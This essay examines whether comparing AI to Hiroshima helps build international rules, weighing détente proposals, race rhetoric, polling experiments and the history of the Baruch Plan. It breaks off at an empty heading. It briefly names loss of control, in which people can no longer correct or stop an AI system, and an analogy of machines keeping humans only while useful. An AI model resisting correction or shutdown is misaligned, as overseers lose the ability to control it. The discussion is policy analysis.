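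Rivals in AI may not know when one of them has moved ahead. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that the important thresholds in AI are harder to observe than nuclear ones, though it also says Cold War strategic thought is still valuable when used with discernment.

The nuclear balance was less calm than Moratto's contrast suggests. Both superpowers kept improving their missiles throughout the Cold War. Ferguson calls the agreements of the 1970s fragile, and McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, notes that several nuclear treaties have collapsed in recent years. Although the competition continued, arms control made parts of it more predictable for a time, which would be worth having in AI as well.

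Changes in AI technology do affect which rules can last. A duty to warn other governments about a model that can design a pathogen would probably outlast a cap on computing power, because the danger is the same however the model works.

Moratto's argument would weaken Cooper's case most if powerful governments believed it. If the US and Chinese governments each thought that only an advantage over the other could make them safe, neither would accept limits before a disaster, and premise 3 of Cooper's argument, that early agreement is possible, would fail. But the reason would be the two governments' beliefs about AI, whatever anyone thinks of the nuclear comparison.

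### Governing AI at home first

In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of Panda's podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. They think the same was true of nuclear weapons, so they are using nuclear history here to correct those who look only at its treaties.

A government that cannot control its own AI companies has little to offer other governments. By Ferguson's account, the United States was far from having that control in June 2026. The federal centre for AI standards had a budget of $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a leading laboratory might earn. Under a new executive order, the government asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but they could refuse.

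But competition with other countries keeps hindering domestic regulation. Donald Trump postponed an earlier version of the order because, he said, he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, makes a similar argument against AI rules in general. Ferguson therefore expects the companies to become less ruthless too if the rivalry with China eases. If he is right, a government that waits to finish its domestic rules before talking to rivals may never finish them.

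The advice is of limited use to Britain, because British law can regulate AI that companies sell or run in Britain, but most of the leading developers are American. Cooper therefore had good reason to look abroad, even though acting before a disaster is easier at home. In a poll Ferguson cites, 76% of Americans thought AI needed regulation and almost 80% of Trump voters wanted more of it, although no AI catastrophe had occurred.

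### Harm without an explosion

*Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that AI would disrupt the world less like a nuclear attack than like a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the explosions. The harm would spread through many linked systems, and nobody could say exactly where it would end. The article's examples of harm from AI were disinformation, political polarisation, and fake images and recordings, all of which were already doing damage.

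Those examples now cover only part of the worry. Two years later, Ferguson feared an all-out cyberattack on the American payments system and a lethal virus designed with an AI model, either of which could arrive suddenly. Slow and sudden harm are both possible, and evidence for one does little to support or rule out the other.

This objection challenges Cooper's account of how governments learn. If the damage builds up gradually, there may never be a day when everyone agrees that the disaster has happened. A government waiting for a Hiroshima would keep waiting while things got worse. Her historical example no longer fits, though her conclusion still holds and is arguably stronger.

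Nuclear winter is also an example of a danger that people learned about without suffering it. Scientists know it only from models and comparisons with events such as volcanic eruptions, yet the prediction changed how people understood nuclear war. So a forecast can change minds, although this example doesn't show whether one can produce a treaty.

### What kind of event "Hiroshima" stands for

Cooper feared AI in the "wrong hands", which is not how Hiroshima happened. Other people use "Hiroshima" to mean a machine that fails, or one that nobody can stop. The table lists each fear with its closest historical case and the rule it would require.

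| Fear | Meaning | Closest case | Rule it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | A government uses AI to cause the harm it intends | Hiroshima, 1945 | Limits on what states may do with AI, including the most advanced states |
| Misuse | Criminals, terrorists or hostile states turn AI to harmful ends | The Khan network, which sold nuclear technology until 2004 | Secure model weights, checks on customers and limits on who gets the most dangerous abilities |
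| Accident | AI fails or misleads people who meant no harm | The Soviet false alarm of 1983 | Testing, human decisions and enough time to check |
| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop the system | The wartime fear of setting fire to the atmosphere | Evidence, before anyone builds or runs the system, that people can stop it |

Non-proliferation would not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, because the only country that had the bomb dropped it. A rule governing deliberate use has to restrain the strongest power. This problem already applies to AI. Ferguson cites reports that the American military used Palantir's targeting software and Anthropic's Claude in its war with Iran, where it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. He thinks such reports exaggerate AI's importance, but they can still frighten America's adversaries.

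The better precedent for what Cooper fears is Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist whose network sold uranium enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His customers did not need to invent the technology, just as a thief who steals a model's weights does not need to train the model. Great powers give up little by accepting rules against this kind of misuse, but such rules are easy to distrust. Ferguson suggests that Beijing reasonably fears an American cyberattack, and Chinese officials who fear one may think the technology is already in the wrong hands.

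On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for an American missile. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alert false and reported a malfunction. The Irregular Warfare Center says arms control scholars have drawn the same lesson from this for four decades, which is that people should stay involved in the decision and have enough time between alert and action. It warns that military AI is now moving in the opposite direction. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) describe how existing AI systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information during a crisis and speed up escalation. Keeping AI away from terrorists would not prevent this, because everyone involved would be authorised to use it.

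Losing control of an AI system has no real nuclear precedent, because a warhead does not act on its own to stop its owners from dismantling it. The fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere is similar in one respect, since nobody could have stopped the reaction once it began. Scientists calculated that risk before the test. But *The Sky Did Not Burn*, published by Arrowsmith Press, notes that Oppenheimer's deeper fear was deliberate annihilation, which the calculation could not rule out.

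Ferguson borrows a better comparison, with horses, from the historian Matthew Lowenstein. The United States had about 20 million farm horses at the peak, between 1910 and 1920, and 1.6 million in 1974. People had nothing against horses, but they bred fewer because engines did the work better. Lowenstein worries that humans would likewise flourish only while more intelligent machines found a use for them or chose to protect them. If that is the danger, rules about hostile people would not address most of it.

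Cooper's demand for early action matters most for loss of control over AI, because people might not get a second chance to write the rules. It matters less for ordinary accidents, because these often come with near misses like Petrov's, and a government that investigates near misses properly can learn from them without suffering a disaster first.

### The case for détente

Ferguson uses the comparison with nuclear weapons, though he knows it is imperfect. He thinks the United States again has a dangerous capability that its main rival lacks, much as it did from 1945 to 1949. Harry Truman's government showed restraint while it had the only atomic bombs. Ferguson doubts that Xi Jinping expects similar restraint from Washington now, and fears that China might act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. That could give Beijing control of TSMC's chip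 factories without an invasion.

He proposes détente, an easing of tension based on arms control. The Soviet Union put off serious talks until it had caught up with the United States, but he argues that China has a reason to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The two countries could use their joint lead to keep models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb from the late 1960s.

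Ferguson makes Cooper's timing argument with a different crisis. His turning point is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and he wants Washington and Beijing to reach détente without another such crisis. He also takes a darker view of the civil nuclear record than Horowitz and Kahn, who mention the small share of energy that comes from nuclear power to show that AI is different. Ferguson cites about 12,300 warheads and 436 working reactors, and sees the numbers as a warning about what people do with a powerful new technology.

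Ferguson's proposal conflates two kinds of verification that Panda (2026) distinguishes in *Trust, but P(verify)*. IAEA safeguards check that a country's civil nuclear programme stays civil, while arms control agreements let rivals check that each is respecting limits on its weapons. Panda and his co-author James McKeon think nuclear experience can still help AI specialists with verification, but complain that these specialists often move freely between the two. Ferguson's plan to stop models like Mythos from spreading belongs with safeguards. It would help against terrorists and criminals, but it would not limit what America could do to China, which he considers the most serious danger. That would require something like an arms control agreement, and he says much less about what it would contain.

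Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think any such agreement would be a blunder. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published a week after Cooper's essay, they stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. A government that expects to win has little reason to bargain away that advantage. Ferguson replies that the United States cannot afford an uncontrolled arms race, since it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024.

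Time is a more immediate problem for him. If other developers can match Mythos within 18 months, a treaty to stop models like it from spreading would have to be agreed far faster than the nuclear test ban, which took eight years. The two governments would do better to focus on abilities that no model has yet, and to agree on how they will respond when a model first shows them.

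## The objection that the comparison itself does harm

Some critics object mainly to how people may act once they believe AI resembles nuclear weapons. They worry that governments will race each other, that the public will overlook harm AI already causes, and that officials will restrict ordinary users. Another objection is that the comparison turns the dead of Hiroshima into a figure of speech. Researchers have tested some of these concerns in experiments with volunteers, though usually with broader messages than Cooper's.

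### Gibbons on the Manhattan Project mindset

Gibbons argues that "AI is like nuclear weapons" has prevailed over more than fifty other comparisons, including those to electricity and to contact with extraterrestrials. In September 2026, in the American national security website War on the Rocks, she examined three aspects she thought other writers had neglected: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing.

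She finds the comparison useful on the question of command. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere on Earth. The head of a frontier AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that might harm millions, although the harm would come later and through other people, who might use the model to attack infrastructure or manipulate markets. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having that power. Some other nuclear states involve more than one person in the decision.

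The case against leaving AI releases to one person is probably stronger than her parallel suggests. The usual defence of the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is that there may be only minutes to respond to an attack. No company has to release a model that quickly.

Safety means different things in the two fields. A nuclear weapon is safe if it never explodes by accident, and specialists use a separate word, security, for protection against theft and sabotage. AI researchers often use "safety" for both, and also for getting a model to do what its developers intend. An official who applied only the nuclear meaning to AI might approve a model that never malfunctions but readily helps a terrorist.

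Gibbons wants the US government to have the space and time to address the threats from advanced AI. A congressional commission and the energy secretary had both invoked the Manhattan Project as a model, but that model works against this goal because people in a race tend to see time spent on precautions as an advantage for their rival.

### Race language in politics

American politicians use the idea of a race to oppose AI rules. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which quotes him, argues that officials and companies use national security strategically to justify sacrificing regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on lobbying in Washington: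 "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". According to the article, some people who talk this way believe it, while others want government contracts or looser rules.

Such talk might also create the race it describes. China may not be racing now, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), but it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. That is plausible, but nuclear language would be only one of the causes. Cruz's sentence doesn't mention a bomb, and the two countries would have commercial and military reasons to compete even if nobody compared AI to nuclear weapons.

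Americans like the idea of leading in AI but do not seem to accept that leading requires giving up rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's talk of a race. Support for American leadership rose with familiarity with AI, so some of it may reflect enthusiasm for the technology more than fear of China. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought being the AI leader was important. But when pollsters made voters choose that April, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

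### Does a Hiroshima warning have the same effect?

Cooper described a disaster that everyone should want to avoid, whereas a Manhattan Project slogan implies an advantage for whoever finishes first. Even the Manhattan Project can serve as a warning. According to a commentary on the progressive American website Common Dreams, scientists justified working on the bomb by the need to beat Nazi Germany, although that threat had largely subsided. The commentary concludes that outpacing rivals does not bring safety.

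The closest experiment is an old one, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which a research group then at Oxford published in 2019. Every American in it read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
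- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the good of all humanity.

Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if that risked worsening the race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The appeal to stay ahead had little effect, but Musk's warning reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27%, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible.

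This is mildly encouraging for Cooper, since a warning about catastrophe reduced support for racing and a nationalist slogan did not increase it. But Hawking's warning about the same danger had little effect, so the result may be partly due to the wording, the speaker or chance. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of race language, because even the comparison group had read that a race was under way.

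Governments may react differently from survey respondents. A general who hears that AI is as powerful as the bomb may conclude that his country needs to get AI first. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb programme after Hiroshima. Cooper reduced this risk by calling for rules that included China, but headlines that equated AI with the bombing increased it because they repeated the idea of enormous power and often left out her proposal.

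### Does fear produce support for rules?

Frightening texts can change what people think about AI, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, recruited Americans online and questioned them before and after they read about AI. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI as though it were human, for instance by saying that models "think", affects readers' views. It made little or no difference. But a separate group of 97 people changed their views substantially after reading extracts from three articles on the dangers of AI, including a passage suggesting that AI might "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

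The nuclear passage was only a small part of that reading, so nobody can tell how much of the change it caused. But the comparison with the other groups showed that rewording the same facts had little effect, while different claims about danger had a large one. A sober article predicting catastrophe might therefore alarm readers about as much as one that mentions Hiroshima.

Alarm does not necessarily lead to political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They also point out that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 when news stories linked AI to suicides. Several of them work for campaign groups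 and want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in finding the most effective message, but no obvious interest in showing that existential risk is a weak one.

Trippenbach and colleagues also explain why nuclear danger was different. By the 1980s, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities from the war. People have no comparable memories of AI extinction. Cooper's phrase links AI to memories of nuclear bombing, which might make the danger easier to imagine, but Trippenbach and colleagues did not report a test of that.

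*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to support regulating it. Neither trust in technology firms nor political ideology made a significant difference. The link with perceived risk fits the idea that warnings build support for rules, but it is only a correlation, and people who already favour regulation may be more willing to call AI dangerous. No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI to Hiroshima changes support for AI rules.

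### Attention to present harms

In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive, and criticises this kind of dismissal. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that Britain's House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. It adds a complaint from the global South that rich countries worry about future suffering while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering" elsewhere. Its example of actual harm is organised misinformation in Kenya, which began before today's chatbots.

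The objection succeeds only if talk of catastrophe causes people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the proposed causal steps and finds them weak. In one version, existential warnings cause hype and investment, but the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the warnings more simply. Even if the warnings did attract money, that would not show that people stopped dealing with present harms.

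Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. The headlines and texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

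Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the change in average ratings after reading about existential risk. A dash means the paper reports no figure.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
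| Capability of causing immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

"Not significant" and "borderline" describe the results after adjustment for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold about three would appear true by chance even if all were false. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result here that supports the distraction objection, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

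The evidence against distraction is therefore fairly good for individual readers over a few minutes, but it does not cover years of repeated headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it does not cover institutions either. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a ministry that assigns ten more officials to one problem may have to take them from another.

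The objection applies less to Cooper than to the extinction statement. She named criminals, terrorists and hostile states, and the Lords counted cyberattacks and terrorist content among the near-term risks that deserved more attention. The passages quoted from her essay don't mention bias, jobs or misinformation, so a critic could still say she chose the present harms that interest a foreign minister.

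### The power of companies

Among critics, the blogger eaarthnet answered Cooper most directly on this point, arguing that the AI equivalent of Hiroshima would be a handful of companies and friendly governments gradually taking control of the tools that shape what people think. In this account, the companies have already taken training data from billions of people without consent and built models to hold users' attention. Safety rules would then protect the companies by keeping out open and locally controlled alternatives.

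The post gives no evidence that safety rules have worked this way, but large companies can usually afford inspections and licences more easily than small rivals. The remedy of open, decentralised AI is harder to defend, because it would reduce the companies' power but also give capable models to the people Cooper fears. The choice depends on whether concentrated power or widespread misuse is the greater danger, and a reference to Hiroshima does little to settle that.

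Experts who warn of catastrophe can have interests of their own. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) reviews a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson about American nuclear experts in the Cold War. Wilson writes that these experts gained money and influence by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. Matias sees many parallels in AI policy in 2026. That is a good reason to ask who pays the people who write AI rules, though a warning can be correct even if the person giving it profits. Outside inspectors would help with both problems, because companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models.

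### Control over ordinary users

Statement ended its coverage of Cooper's essay by asking how to stop governments from using AI regulation to cut much of the population off from legitimate and experimental uses. The nuclear comparison strengthens this worry because private citizens have no legitimate use for warheads, whereas banning private AI in the same way would take away tools that students, small firms and researchers use legitimately.

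Neither Statement nor eaarthnet gives an example of a government using Hiroshima to justify such limits, and Cooper did not propose any in the quoted passages. But keeping AI out of the wrong hands tends to affect everyone else. A company that wants to exclude terrorists has to identify its customers and monitor their requests. If it does this only for a few dangerous abilities, such as help with designing a pathogen, most users will hardly notice. Identity checks for every chatbot would be much more intrusive and would probably add little protection, since most conversations are harmless.

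### The people of Hiroshima

No Japanese official, newspaper or survivors' group seems to have responded publicly to Cooper. Survivors' groups had a more immediate dispute that month with the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, who said on 17 July 2026 that Japan should "discuss nuclear-related policies without taboo". Satoshi Tanaka, who represents survivors' organisations in Hiroshima, called his remarks "utterly unforgivable", according to Xinhua's *A-bomb survivors' groups in Japan's Hiroshima criticize DM's nuclear-related remarks* (2026). Tanaka thought Koizumi was questioning Japan's policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, making them or allowing them into the country. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with reasons to publicise criticism of a Japanese defence minister, but the report draws on local media.

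Hiroshima's own leaders use the city's name as a warning. At the anniversary ceremony on 6 August, Mayor Kazumi Matsui said that playing down the inhumanity of nuclear weapons could lead to "another Hiroshima or Nagasaki", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (2026). He was referring specifically to nuclear war. Japan's government has also accepted the city's name on the G7's AI principles, but it objected in 2025 when Donald Trump used the bombing to justify an attack. It would be hard to argue from this record that nobody may mention Hiroshima when discussing AI.

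A stronger objection is to how Cooper used Hiroshima. In her account, it was followed by a success, the agreement on nuclear technology. Matsui sees the danger that began in 1945 as still present. At the same ceremony, he urged the major powers to stop defending their nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and Cooper's government has such weapons.

Her sentence also leaves out who dropped the bomb. The Next Web quotes her as saying that the world saw the "terrifying power of the new technology at Hiroshima", as if the technology had acted alone. Cooper could have answered both criticisms in another sentence or two by saying who used the bomb and admitting that later agreements left thousands of nuclear weapons in place.

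## Did nuclear agreement come because of Hiroshima?

Cooper has the order of events right, since every nuclear agreement came after August 1945, but it is much less clear that Hiroshima produced them. People were proposing international control of the bomb more than a year before the United States used it, and the first attempt to negotiate it afterwards failed. The first lasting agreement, which created the IAEA, took effect almost twelve years after the bombing, when three countries already had nuclear weapons.

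### Proposals before the bombing

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England that the Americans and British were building a bomb. He thought the danger might draw the wartime allies together if they discussed it early. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, hoping to persuade them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on control before anyone used the weapon. In a memorandum that July, he warned that without an agreement, "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage. He quoted the passage in his open letter to the United Nations, *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950).

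The memorandum was vague about how control would work. It did not cover verification, raw materials or existing weapons, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951 written with AI in mind. By March 1945 Bohr had added that every major industrial and military enterprise would be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the rules as the technology developed.

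Bohr persuaded neither Roosevelt nor Churchill, although he left his meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression. In September 1944 the two leaders rejected a suggestion to tell the world about "tube alloys", the British code name for the project (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

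Their secrecy achieved less than they supposed, because Soviet spies were already reporting on the project. Telling Stalin about it would therefore have given away little, and might have made him slightly less suspicious. But Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, so an early approach alone seems unlikely to have produced the openness Bohr wanted.

Some American officials had similar ideas. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the country's wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. In April 1945 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told the new president, Harry Truman, that within four months the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city. He added in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945)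 that it was "practically certain" the country could not keep its monopoly indefinitely.

In *The Franck Report*, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory proposed exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, June 1945). They argued that the secret would last only a few years and that nobody could monopolize the world's uranium. They expected other governments to fear the bomb too and to want an agreement, so they saw a lack of trust as the main obstacle. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an agreement needed.

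The scientists also argued that even if agreement was impossible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb to lengthen its lead, because a race would begin as soon as the bomb became known. To enforce an agreement, they suggested that an international board could either ration uranium ore or allow unlimited production and keep track of every pound.

Four senior physicists advising the government disagreed with Franck and colleagues, who expected the shock of the bomb's use to ruin the chances of international agreement. In their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945), Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They leaned towards other scientists who thought that using the bomb would save American lives and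 improve the prospects for agreement. Scientists were therefore already disagreeing about Cooper's premise two months before Hiroshima.

### The first attempt at control

For a few months the advisers seemed to be right. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created it in its first resolution on 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima.

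The proposals that followed were far more ambitious than anything else diplomats were discussing. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of the bomb and partly to the war that had just ended, which made people doubt that ordinary politics could keep the peace. The United States was also influential enough to build new institutions, and scientists campaigned hard for control. Hiroshima was therefore only one of several causes, and an AI disaster in peacetime might not lead to such ambitious proposals.

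The most detailed plan was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946, which Oppenheimer and four other consultants drafted for the State Department. A reactor can produce both electricity and plutonium for bombs, so if countries ran their own reactors and promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to work out what each country intended. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection could do this reliably, because rivalry between countries would encourage cheating.

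They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines, run the plants that produced material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run less dangerous reactors under licence. A country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose, and the authority could treat the mine as a "red light" without waiting for proof of a weapon. The authority would also develop the technology itself, because inspectors who only policed others would soon fall behind and miss new ways of cheating.

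The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be left far ahead if the system collapsed. Part of the plan depended on the authority "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb, which the consultants wrongly believed was possible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. Each of the five great powers could veto action by the UN Security Council, and Baruch wanted to remove that right in atomic cases. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

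Accounts differ on how much else Baruch changed. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department, calls enforcement his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe think he also made the plan friendlier to private mining companies and tougher on the Soviet Union, by asking for a survey of its resources as a first step. The speech partly supports both accounts. Baruch wanted the authority to bring the world's uranium under its "dominion", while interfering as little as possible with existing business arrangements.

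The veto received more attention than it deserved. Henry Wallace, the Commerce Secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. A Soviet veto would not have stopped them. Baruch also made it harder for himself to compromise by emphasizing the veto so much in public.

### Inspection first or disarmament first?

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different treaty. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy the existing ones, all of which belonged to the United States, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

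| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | An international authority surveys uranium and takes over dangerous plants | All countries stop making bombs and destroy those they have |
| Later step | The United States stops making bombs and gives up its stock | Countries work out the details of control |
| If the process stops halfway | The United States still has its bombs and knows where the Soviet mines and plants are | The United States has no bombs, while the Soviet Union has a large army and perhaps a hidden bomb programme |

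Each side proposed a sequence of steps that required the other to take the first serious risk. Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only two advantages in the negotiations, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything.

Soviet fears of inspection were reasonable. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb, and American planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about the country. An inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown those planners what to target. The United States also had a secret to protect, because it had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947.

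The American objection was just as strong. A ban without inspection would have left Washington relying on Stalin's word. *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, a New Zealand newspaper report from August 1946, says Gromyko dismissed the importance of inspection as greatly exaggerated. Under a ban, Washington would have kept the knowledge and factories to build new bombs, but it had been sending its soldiers home and depended increasingly on the bomb to deter an attack on Europe.

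Soviet diplomats softened their position slightly that autumn. The historian David Holloway describes Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still wanted a veto over punishment and an early ban on atomic weapons.

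On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted 10-0 for a report based on Baruch's plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the New York Herald Tribune, reported the vote as a historic agreement and a triumph for the American side. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan never took effect. More than three years into the talks, speakers in the UN General Assembly were still arguing about whether a ban needed enforcement from the start. By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, in August 1949. The commission ended in 1952.

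### Why the talks collapsed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, any of which might have been enough. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the talks. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned it. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his bombs either.

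Many American officials saw little reason to give up a weapon they expected to have to themselves for years. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one, partly because he was relying on a secret Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium. The Soviets took four years, as Franck and colleagues had thought possible. Quarrels over eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey then destroyed what trust there was, and by mid-1946 Washington and Moscow were both negotiating mainly for propaganda.

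The shock also wore off quickly. A week after Baruch's speech, and ten months after the "first shock of horror", The Spectator (1946) in London was writing about the need to keep the question before the public. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Franck and colleagues were therefore right that a race would follow, but nobody can show that a demonstration would have prevented it. An explosion on a desert island would have revealed the same weapon to Stalin, and Franck's group expected the race to start the morning after any demonstration unless an agreement followed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this was a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They find it more useful to study how officials behaved than to draw conclusions from the outcome.

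Cooper says governments saw the bomb's power and then worried about it falling into the wrong hands. They did worry about that in the 1940s, but they responded mainly with secrecy and control of uranium, which they had begun before Hiroshima. The policy soon excluded Britain too.

### Britain's part

Cooper also saw parallels with a postwar consensus on nuclear safety that Britain helped to build, but Britain's record is more mixed. British scientists studied the bomb seriously before the Americans did, and according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, their government's conviction helped turn a set of slow American committees into a major project. In return, Roosevelt promised Churchill in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat.

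The promise did not last. In April 1946 Truman told the British that it covered only basic science, and in August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, America's first non-proliferation law. The act forbade sharing information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards against weapons were working. The ban applied to Britain too, although it had helped to build the bomb.

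Britain publicly supported international control, and its delegate, Alexander Cadogan, voted for Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946. Nine days later a small group of ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. This was not necessarily hypocritical, since the ministers could see that the plan was likely to fail and that American help had ended. But Hiroshima and the American secrecy that followed led Britain to build a bomb before they led it to sign any treaty. Britain tested the weapon off Australia in October 1952, and full nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed in 1958.

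Britain helped make the later agreements. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957 to 1963, pressed for a test ban, and Britain was one of the three countries that negotiated the final text. It was also one of the three governments that held the official copies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cooper can fairly claim this history, but Britain had a place in those talks partly because it had its own bombs to test, and it has no comparable position in frontier AI.

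### The agreements that lasted

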